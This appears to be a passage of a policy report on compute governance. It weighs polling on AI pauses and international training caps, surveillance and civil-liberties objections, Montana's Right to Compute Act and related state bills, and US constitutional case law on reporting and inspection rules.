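*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system called a Compute Pause Button. It would combine a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers of computing power, licences, and limits built into the chips. Some of the hardware it relies on isn't ready.

One proposal would let the cap keep up with better training methods. An expert panel would test new models on a broad range of tasks and could lower the cap whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. This would make the rule more accurate, but a developer planning next year's run couldn't be sure it would still be legal.

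Another difficulty is how a cap would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a company has built a large data centre.

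That is much less demanding than a year's notice and the surrender of a country's chips. Governments may find it easier to sign an agreement they can leave, as Finke argues, but an easy exit also makes each government less confident that the others will stay. Voters might also find a fixed term easier to accept than an open-ended halt that could last decades.

### The 2023 survey on a global data-centre ban

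The closest direct test of public support for an international cap dates from 2023, when the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked Americans about advanced AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It found that 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans, and 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development.

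The survey question only roughly matches the draft treaty. The question proposed banning very large data centres, whereas the treaty would let data centres operate under inspection but would also cover much smaller sites, such as three servers in a university basement. Respondents were not told about inspectors, research bans or China's veto.

Respondents may also have interpreted "smarter than humans" differently. The survey didn't define terms such as superintelligence, and 24% of respondents thought superintelligence already existed. Some of that 24% may have believed they were agreeing to close data centres that companies were already using.

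Another pair of questions in the survey shows the effect of acquiescence. 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing the same regulation. The two figures add up to 108%, so they can't both accurately measure what people wanted.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that 8 people in every 100 agree with whatever they read and the other 92 answer consistently. Then 63 really support the regulation and 29 really oppose it, which produces exactly the survey's results:

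63 + 8 = 71
29 + 8 = 37

If the same 8 in 100 people also agreed with the data-centre ban, its real support would be 56% instead of 64%, still a majority. The true number of habitual agreers could be higher, because some people may have rejected both statements. If it exceeded 14 in 100, real support for the ban would be below half.

Measured support can also depend on who is surveyed. The Sentience Institute repeated its survey in late 2024 with two groups of Americans. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 66% of the more representative group supported banning the development of sentient AI, compared with 57% of a group from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The Prolific group was more liberal, more educated and more familiar with AI, but those differences didn't reliably explain the gap.

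The report on that wave gives no new figure for the data-centre ban, but it explains that the survey's agreement percentages exclude people who answer "no opinion". If the Sentience Institute calculated the 64% in the same way, support among all adults was lower.

Trust helps to explain who supported limits in 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the AIMS answers and found that people who trusted the government, or thought AI was risky, were more likely to favour both slowing AI and banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Only 23% trusted the companies to put safety ahead of profits, according to *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the survey. Distrust of the industry therefore helps the case for a cap, but a treaty would also give governments much new power, so people who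 distrust governments have reason to hesitate.

### Newer polls on pauses and treaties

More recent surveys cover parts of the idea. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on development until someone proves it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Well over a third must have supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at the same time. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution.

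In a Gallup survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is strong evidence that Americans would accept somewhat slower AI development for safety. It is only weak evidence that they would support a cap, because "rules" could mean almost anything and Gallup did not ask respondents to give up the largest models altogether.

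The best comparison for a treaty with an enforcement agency is a University of Maryland survey on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents were given arguments for and against a ban, including the argument that limits on the United States and its allies would give enemies an advantage. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty and an international agency to enforce it, with almost no difference between the parties. Support was down from 81% in 2024.

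Americans evidently don't reject international enforcement on principle, and fear of falling behind a rival doesn't necessarily change their minds. But a weapons ban affects ordinary citizens very little, whereas a training cap would restrict a technology many of them use at work and bring foreign inspectors into private companies.

Public support may also depend on which countries are involved. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, a majority supported international coordination with allies, though only 49% of Republicans did. That support can't be assumed to extend to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, which would begin with China. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, the United States and China were also the only two countries where respondents showed no preference for international rules.

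### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research organisation RAND conducted in March and April 2025. RAND asked respondents how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, meaning those that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or higher and 48% chose 10.

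Respondents then picked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

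Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, which is probably what some respondents meant. Others may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list to run such powerful systems. A person with that view might favour a cap, since nobody would then get to operate the systems, or might also distrust the international body that enforced it. Because the survey can't separate these groups, it is weaker evidence for multinational control than the popularity of partnerships suggests.

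The question covered running AI systems as well as inspecting other people's. Running them fits a jointly owned AI laboratory better than a treaty that forbids large training runs.

The same respondents also cared about rivalry with China. On ten-point scales, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. People who were more worried about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms to run advanced AI, but they weren't significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a partnership. Each extra point in their rating of monitoring's importance raised the odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%.

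These results suggest that many Americans could accept international oversight while still wanting their country to lead. But the draft agreement would also require them to accept the loss of America's technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks. The survey also didn't specify whether a multinational partnership would include China.

### The surveillance objection

The main civil-liberties argument against a worldwide cap has four premises:

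1. A cap needs verification, because countries won't stop training large models on trust.
2. Verification requires governments to monitor privately owned chips.
3. The monitoring has to expand as training gets cheaper.
4. Governments could abuse the power this gives them.

If all four premises are true, a rule aimed at a few companies could grow into a permanent system for watching anyone with a powerful computer. Supporters of a cap mostly accept the first premise, but they can reply that how much verification is needed depends on where governments set the limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from outside, for example by their electricity use. A hidden site just below that size would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the level at which two earlier treaty proposals would ban training. Governments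 could verify a cap that high largely with satellites and power records, and with few searches of private buildings.

The draft's limit is a thousand times lower, so this reply doesn't help it much. A higher cap would be less intrusive but would allow models that the draft's supporters consider far too dangerous. Any cap may also become harder to enforce if developers can spread training across many sites.

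The reply to the second premise is that governments already inspect private businesses when the danger is serious. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. The draft exempts small clusters and includes some privacy protections. The technical body's staff would examine training data under supervision, the system would log their access, and inspectors couldn't remove data from the site.

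These protections make the monitoring more acceptable, but AI data is often more personal than the data held at a power station. Training data can include medical records, bank details and trade secrets. The draft also lets inspectors rerun a data centre's declared work to check that its owner described it honestly. If the work was answering chatbot users, a carelessly designed check could expose their questions. The agreement provides for monitoring researchers too, through interviews and checks on where they work. Constitutional limits on searches could restrict some of this monitoring in the United States, but they wouldn't protect researchers in China.

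The third premise is the hardest for supporters to answer. Historically, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. To keep catching the same models, governments would have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate:

16 ÷ 3^2.5 ≈ 1

After two and a half years, the owner of a single H100 would have to register it. Just over a year later, the limit would cover a powerful home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

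The draft's answer is to stop research that makes training more efficient, so that the threshold can stay where it is. This is coherent, and it explains why the draft restricts research at all. But the restriction protects the privacy of computer owners by limiting what scientists may study, teach and publish, which many people would consider the worse intrusion. It would also have to work almost perfectly, because if a few researchers continued in secret, or an unrelated field produced a more efficient method, governments would again have to choose between a weaker cap and wider monitoring. The draft already mentions that the cluster limit might need to fall to eight chips.

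Scher and colleagues concede the fourth premise, that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from using it to rule. They also say that governments already have extensive surveillance powers, and that narrow legal authority, openness and shared control between countries could limit abuse. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

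Whether this argument is convincing depends on what someone already believes about AI. A person who expects companies to build superintelligence soon may reasonably see chip inspections as the smaller threat to freedom. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or impossible would be accepting new surveillance to guard against a danger they don't expect. Pointing to existing surveillance also does little to reassure people who think there is too much of it.

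The safeguards are uneven. Shared control could stop the United States from using the technical body against Chinese companies, or China from using it against American ones, but it would do little for a citizen whose own government misused the list of AI researchers. Only governments could use the agreement's dispute procedure, so a chip owner or scientist with a complaint would have to rely on national courts, which are least dependable where abuse is most likely.

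None of the polls described here presented this argument to respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question didn't specify who would control it. Under the draft agreement, the American and Chinese governments could have the power to disable chips remotely when they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. Many of the 86% might still agree after hearing that, but the survey doesn't show how many.

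## Montana's Right to Compute Act and the civil-liberties objection

Fear that governments will monitor private computers is a central objection to a worldwide treaty, and it has already led to a state law. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to recognise a "right to compute". Its state and local authorities now need an unusually strong reason to restrict the ownership or lawful use of computers. Supporters of such laws cite the compute thresholds in Biden's executive order and SB 1047 as examples of what they want to prevent.

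### What the Act protects

In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature declared that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. The constitution separately protects individual privacy, but the Act doesn't draw on that right.

The Act requires any restriction to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts call this test strict scrutiny. The government must identify an interest of the highest order in protecting the public, prove that the restriction is needed, and show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal.

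Courts judge most business regulation far more leniently. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favour of the Act, explains that a judge will normally uphold an economic law if there is any conceivable reason for it, even one the legislature never gave. Suppose a town bans server rooms from its centre because of noise. The noise would be reason enough under the lenient test, but Montana's test would also require the town to show that soundproofing or a noise limit wouldn't solve the problem.

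The Act's definition of "computational resources" covers almost anything that processes, stores or transmits information, so a laptop and a 500-megawatt data centre get the same protection. The Act lists four compelling interests: risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure, fraud and deception, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres. Catastrophic risk from advanced AI isn't among them, but the list is open-ended. The preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public safety, which would help the state defend a limit in court.

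The Act's only new duty is that anyone using an AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. They can write it after the system is running. The Act doesn't require anyone to submit the policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one. An earlier version required a way to shut the system down. Legislators removed that requirement, though the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* still describes it as part of the law.

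Montana's law cannot override federal rules, so it could not have blocked Biden's order and couldn't block the Sanders-Casar bill. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) nevertheless presents a right to compute as a "firewall" against measures such as Biden's order.

Appleseed AI expects the Act to make legislators justify new AI laws with evidence, but it may not bind future Montana legislatures. A legislature can generally override an earlier one's statute, so a later law on training runs would probably prevail unless judges agreed that the state constitution contains a right to compute. The Act is therefore a much firmer limit on cities, counties and state agencies than on the legislature.

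The Act's key sentence is also ambiguous. It describes restrictions on computing with the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every restriction infringes those rights, or that strict scrutiny applies only after a challenger proves an infringement. The word "citizens" leaves room to argue about whether companies have the same protection as people.

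### The votes in Montana and the bills in other states

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator from Billings, sponsored the bill, and the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, promoted it. Every senator voted for it, including all 18 Democrats. The House was much more divided. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) records that a committee approved the bill 20 to 0, with eight Democrats in favour. Six days later, only three Democrats supported it on the floor. The House gave final approval 61 to 38, and Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed the bill on April 16.

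Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to compute explained*, say that Montana's Right to Compute Act passed with broad bipartisan support. That is true of the Senate vote but hardly of the House vote. Both writers work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for fewer restrictions on new technology.

Four months after Gianforte signed the Act, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, adopted a nearly identical one. ALEC promoted it again in a set of AI policy proposals in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Legislators in at least three other states have introduced their own versions.

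| State | Measure | Main difference from Montana's Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | House Bill 392 | Protects developing and deploying AI as well as using it; exempts the legislature | Approved by a House committee in June 2026; no vote by the full House as of August |
| New Hampshire | House Bill 1124 | Adds a right to privacy; imposes no infrastructure duty | Passed the House in March 2026; sent for further study and did not become law |
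| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment | Would have put the right in the state constitution, with no stated exceptions | Rejected by the House in January 2026 |
| South Carolina | House Bill 4657 | Closely follows Montana's Act | In committee in early 2026 |

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is clearer than Montana's law in two ways. It protects "any person's" lawful computing, which avoids the problem with "citizens", and it binds only state agencies and local governments. A future Ohio legislature could therefore pass a reporting law like California's without meeting the test. The bill also copies what looks like a misprint in Montana's Act, which cites "ISO/IEC 4200" instead of the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001.

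A New Hampshire House committee opposed the constitutional amendment 17 to 0, according to Plural's *CACR 6* (2025), and the full House killed it. Two months later the House passed the ordinary bill by voice vote after a committee recommended it 15 to 0, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026). The House probably treated the two differently in part because under the amendment the right "shall not be infringed", while the bill allowed restrictions that passed strict scrutiny. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists the bill as sent to interim study.

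In Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket*, critics warn that right-to-compute laws could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, who supported Montana's bill, said it would help make the state a "world-class destination" for AI and data centre investment, according to the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*.

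### A small data centre sues Missoula

So far, the Act has had its main practical effect in local disputes over data centres. In autumn 2026 the city of Missoula changed its zoning to block new data centres. CubCloud AI, a local company, sued the city on November 4 (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The company has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area, and it wants to add a building (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2026, *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana*).

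The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that brings lawsuits to limit government power, represents CubCloud. Its lawyer argues that a rule broad enough to cover such a small site can't be narrowly tailored to prevent noise, light or pollution. This is a strong argument, because Missoula could limit those things directly. The city attorney replies that the Act doesn't entitle data centre companies to build wherever they want.

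Another Montana law may help the city. The Montana Legislature's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* bars local governments from keeping cryptocurrency mining businesses out of industrial zones. The Right to Compute Act has no such explicit rule for data centres, so Missoula can argue that legislators would have included one if they had meant to override zoning. However, the Act's definition of government actions includes ordinances and permits.

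The Act had made some officials cautious even before any ruling. When a developer proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition for a rule requiring two-thirds of county voters to approve any such project. The county commission's chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). The campaign needed 16,650 valid signatures and did not make the November ballot. Missoula County's commissioners nonetheless unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium in July (Montana Public Radio, 2026, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*).

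Montana's politicians have also moved toward regulating data centres since 2025. Drew reports in *Montana voters seek oversight of data center construction* that the state Democratic Party now supports a two-year moratorium. Ellie Boldman, a Democrat in the Senate that passed the Act unanimously, has requested a bill to ban large data centres statewide and defends the ban in the Flathead Beacon's *Montana Should Be the First State to Ban Data Centers* (2026). Szpaller reports in *Lawmakers don't want ratepayers saddled with data center costs* that Zolnikov himself is leading work on a bill to stop utilities from passing data centres' costs on to households. His bill is compatible with a right to compute because it would determine who pays for the electricity without restricting companies' use of it.

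### Computers as property

The first civil-liberties argument is that people should be free to use their own computers as they like unless they harm someone. Barkley and Chinault imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They concede that SB 1047 targeted only the largest developers, but fear that the bill would have made smaller amounts of computing easier to regulate later.

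Federal courts give property owners fairly limited protection against regulation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but a rule that restricts how an owner can use property often doesn't count as a taking. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court held that New York City owed nothing to the owner of Grand Central Terminal after refusing to allow an office tower above it. The owner could still run the station as before. In *Lucas* (1992), the Court required compensation when a rule leaves land with no economic use. It added that owners of personal property, such as goods for sale, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

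By these standards, a reporting duty takes no property, and a training cap still lets owners use their chips for smaller runs or for answering users' questions. The national data centre moratorium is more vulnerable because it would stop work on half-finished buildings. Even an untested claim can make a small local government back down. After Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium, a company sued in federal court for $100 million, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The county repealed the moratorium within weeks, according to the law firm's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

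Trade secrets can be property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's data secret and then discloses it. A reporting law that guarantees confidentiality therefore reassures companies and gives them some legal protection.

The best reply to the property argument is that owners have always had to follow safety rules. People register cars and need permits for explosives, and few regard this as an attack on ownership. Companies and individuals have the same right to compensation for a taking, but individuals may have more at stake. A developer that can't carry out its largest training run loses money, whereas a person who can't use a home computer may lose access to work, correspondence and much of their private life.

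No threshold near 10^26 FLOP would affect a family. The fear that it would set a precedent for lower limits is more reasonable, because the draft treaty's chip limits might have to fall a long way. So far, though, state law has moved in the opposite direction, and California and New York now apply most of their requirements only to developers with large revenues.

### Code as speech, and reports as compelled speech

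The second argument is that programming is a form of expression. On this view, the government can't require permission to build a model any more than it can require a license to publish a book, and requiring a report forces a developer to speak.

The leading cases on whether code is speech grew out of American controls on exporting encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange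 ideas.

These decisions are weaker support for a right to train models than they first appear. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The order targeted what the program did. A training cap likewise limits how many operations a machine carries out, whatever ideas the developer wants to express. Model weights are also harder than code to describe as communication, since they consist of billions of numbers that nobody reads. A ban on publishing research, as in the draft treaty, would be far more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

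Whether a reporting requirement unconstitutionally compels speech depends largely on what the developer must disclose and to whom. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. The Court limited that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), ruling against California's compulsory notices for pregnancy clinics. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment firm's claim that reporting its holdings to a regulator violated the First Amendment. A confidential report of training compute looks similar, because it also gives facts to one agency.

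Requiring public reports carries more legal risk for the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, finding that these provisions probably forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A developer might make the same argument against SB 53, which requires it to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state could answer that a safety framework describes the company's own procedures, which is closer to a factual disclosure. The Ninth Circuit covers both California and Montana, so federal trial judges in both states must follow its decision.

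One reply to the free-speech objection is that reporting a $70 million training run is part of operating a business. This is better than replying that the First Amendment protects only people, because companies have free-speech rights too. An individual who publishes code for others to study is much closer to Bernstein's position, and a rule requiring that person to register first would be much harder to defend.

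### Reports and inspections as searches

Compulsory disclosure can also resemble a search, especially when an official can demand records without going to a judge. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it protects businesses much less than homes.

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to demand reports from companies as long as the agency had legal authority, the request was clear and the information was relevant. The Court added that corporations can't claim the same right to privacy as individuals. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld rules requiring banks to keep customer records and report large transactions. That decision is good support for a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers.

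Inspection on demand is harder to justify. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest records whenever officers asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being punished for refusing it. Some heavily regulated businesses have less protection, but the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. SB 1047 would have made cloud providers show customer records to the attorney general on request, so under *Patel* they would probably have needed a way to challenge a request before being penalised for refusing it.

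A state can largely meet the search objection with a law that calls for specific facts, lets companies object before paying a penalty, and requires a warrant for anything more intrusive.

Customers may still have privacy rights in records that a company holds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get detailed records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Under that reasoning, a person's chatbot questions would get much more protection than a record of who rented 10,000 chips. Home electricity use falls between the two. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that collecting smart-meter readings from homes in Naperville, Illinois, was a search, but a reasonable one, partly because the city wasn't using the readings to prosecute people. Officials who used such readings to look for illegal chips would have a weaker case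 that the search was reasonable.

Established civil-liberties organisations helped bring several of these cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Bernstein. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented Carpenter, and lawyers from its Ohio branch represented Junger. All three clients were individuals, so supporting them doesn't commit either group to opposing confidential reports from AI companies. The cases are a better guide to how the groups might view identity checks on ordinary cloud customers or limits on publishing code.

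### Applying Montana's test to three measures

Suppose a Montana agency, with the authority to do so, adopted three rules: companies must report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, no training run may exceed that level, and any cluster with more than 16 H100 chips must be registered. Suppose also that companies can invoke the Act.

The reporting duty would have the best chance of surviving. The agency could argue that strict scrutiny doesn't apply, because a developer that files a report can still use its computers as before. A challenger would reply that the Act covers any "condition" that restricts computer use. If the judge agreed, the agency would need to show that preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest and that its own reports would help. It should easily show the first, but might struggle with the second, because California already receives reports from the same developers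 and makes them publish their safety frameworks. Montana would have to explain what it needed that it couldn't learn from those documents.

A training cap restricts how owners use their machines, so it would almost certainly face strict scrutiny. The agency might claim that a run above the cap isn't a "lawful purpose", but that would let any government avoid the Act by making an activity illegal. The biggest problem would be tailoring, because compute is only a crude proxy for risk, and safety tests or security rules would be less restrictive. The agency's best answer is that tests come too late if the run itself is dangerous, but it would need evidence that this danger begins near 10^26 FLOP. It would also have to explain how a cap in Montana would make anyone safer when a developer could train the same model in Idaho.

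Registration of small clusters seems the mildest of the three for an owner, who would fill in a form and keep the chips. But it would be surprisingly hard to justify. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need this long to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 500 years

Montana couldn't plausibly claim that it needed to find such clusters to enforce a 10^26 FLOP threshold. The rule would mostly affect universities and small companies. A register of clusters with at least 10,000 H100s, which could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days, would be much easier to defend. The lower limit makes sense only alongside a far stricter cap, such as the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP, and the agency would then have to justify that cap too.

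### What the public thinks of the objection

In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 American adults with two civil-liberties arguments about a proposal to regulate AI companies. The proposal would require the companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained their AI. They would summarise the training data and describe how they got it, but would not hand over sensitive information about individuals. Respondents read two arguments for the proposal and two against it, all printed in full in the Program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

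| Argument | Side | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can't reveal every problem, so the government needs to see how the AI was trained | For | 78% |
| Without access, the government may never learn that a company collected data illegally | For | 80% |
| The government shouldn't force companies to hand over information, which could leak | Against | 59% |
| Demanding information without going to a judge amounts to an unconstitutional search | Against | 66% |

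After reading all four arguments, 74% of respondents favoured the proposal and 26% opposed it. At least 40% must therefore have found the search argument convincing and still favoured disclosure (66 + 74 − 100 = 40). This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a person can find an objection convincing and still decide that the benefits outweigh it.

Respondents also gave up nothing by calling an argument convincing, and majorities did so for every argument against the survey's five domestic proposals. Still, the only argument that more respondents found convincing than the search argument was the warning that federal officials would insert their own bias into AI tests, at 69%. The argument that labels on deepfakes would violate free speech was convincing to 57%. That argument concerned a different proposal, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many Americans find the search objection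 at least as persuasive as the speech objection.

Similar shares of Republicans (67%), Democrats (65%) and independents (64%) found the search argument convincing. Even so, 77% of Republicans, 76% of Democrats and 61% of independents favoured disclosure. Overall support had hardly changed from 72% in 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

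The survey also asked people to rate the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". In response, 65% chose 6 or more and another 18% chose exactly 5, so 83% found it at least tolerable. Only 74% favoured it, so at least 9% opposed disclosure but didn't see it as an intolerable violation of rights.

These results are more informative than those of most polls on AI rules because respondents heard the objections first, and experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments. They are consistent with AIPI's finding that only 10% of voters saw the monitoring of large training runs as an undue restriction on companies. But the sample came from opt-in online panels, and only 7.9% of those invited responded.

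Like this proposal, compute reporting requires a private company to tell the government how it built a model. It is less intrusive in that a compute total reveals nothing about the contents of the training data. But Biden's rule would have gone further than this proposal by requiring regular reports without a specific request, including on future plans and security measures.

Disclosure also had a different purpose in the survey, which concerned AI that makes decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical care. One argument for disclosure was that companies might have taken people's health records or images of children, so respondents could favour it to protect their own privacy. A report that a company used 10^26 FLOP does not protect their privacy, and its main benefit, early warning of a dangerous model, is harder to picture. Support for compute reporting could therefore be lower,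 even among people who accept that the government may demand information from AI companies.

The survey had no questions about a right to compute or duties on individuals. Someone who supports requiring large companies to describe their training data might strongly object to registering a home computer, so the 74% can't be used to defend registering small clusters.

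## How the cases compare: question wording, and the gap between voters and officials

Six of the seven cases are attempts to supervise or limit computing, while Montana's Act is meant to prevent such limits. For each case, the table gives the poll whose question was closest to the measure, which is not always the poll with the highest number.

| Case | Who bears the burden | What it forbids | Closest poll result and its wording | Main rights objection | Political outcome |
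|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, 2023 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of the largest clusters | Failing to report | 71%: monitoring of large training runs is important and should be stronger (AIPI) | Forced disclosure of trade secrets | Revoked in January 2025; voluntary framework since June 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; cloud providers | Releasing an unreasonably risky model | 62%: support the bill, after hearing both sides (AIPI and Ball) | Freedom to publish open models | Vetoed in 2024; milder SB 53 in force since January 2026 |
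| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Offering such a model without assessing and reducing its risks | 56% of choices: rules for safety, not innovation; compute not mentioned (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Few; most objections were about competitiveness | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| State and local data-centre bans | Builders and landowners | New construction, usually for a limited time | 67%: a one-year ban on construction (Marquette) | Property rights | Several statewide pauses; voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures |
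| Bills in Congress | Data-centre builders; developers above 10^25 FLOP | Construction, and advanced training until rules exist | 21%: a temporary ban over mandatory standards; 63%: the same ban over no regulation (AIPI) | Property rights; prison terms based on vague definitions | No vote on either bill |
| International cap | Developers, researchers and owners of more than 16 H100s | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | 64%: a global ban on data centres able to train AI smarter than humans (Sentience Institute, 2023) | Surveillance of private computers | A draft only |
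| Montana's Right to Compute Act | State and local authorities | Restricting computing without a compelling reason | No poll on the right itself; 74% favoured disclosure after hearing it called an unconstitutional search (Program for Public Consultation) | The Act puts the objection into law | In force since 2025; first lawsuit in November 2026 |

Support doesn't fall steadily as the measures get stricter. A worldwide ban on the largest data centres had 64% support, slightly more than a California bill that would have left every training run legal. Either people care little how strict a rule is, or the question wording didn't make the strictness clear.

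### Who pays, and what else is on offer

Most of these measures put their direct costs on a few rich companies, which may be why majorities support so many of them. Biden's reporting rule and SB 1047 fit this explanation well.

Fewer people support a local data centre if it would raise their energy bills. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The first $5 lowered support by 14 points and the next $45 by only 11, so many people seem to object to paying anything at all.

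This would also explain why construction bans are popular, since residents expect to pay for construction but not for a ban. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in which the expected effect on local quality of life mattered more than power prices.

The explanation fails for the bills in Congress. AIPI asked two questions about a temporary ban that would have cost the same people the same amount in each, yet support was 21% in one and 63% in the other. The explanation doesn't account for the Oregon results either, where 89% wanted safety tests and 66% wanted a construction moratorium, although companies would bear most of the direct cost of both.

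Nobody has properly tested the explanation on a training cap. None of the polls told respondents that a cap might mean giving something up, such as better medical software or some of a pension fund's returns. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries in which demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply when respondents considered a case where the technology also created jobs. This suggests that mentioning what a cap might sacrifice could affect support for it.

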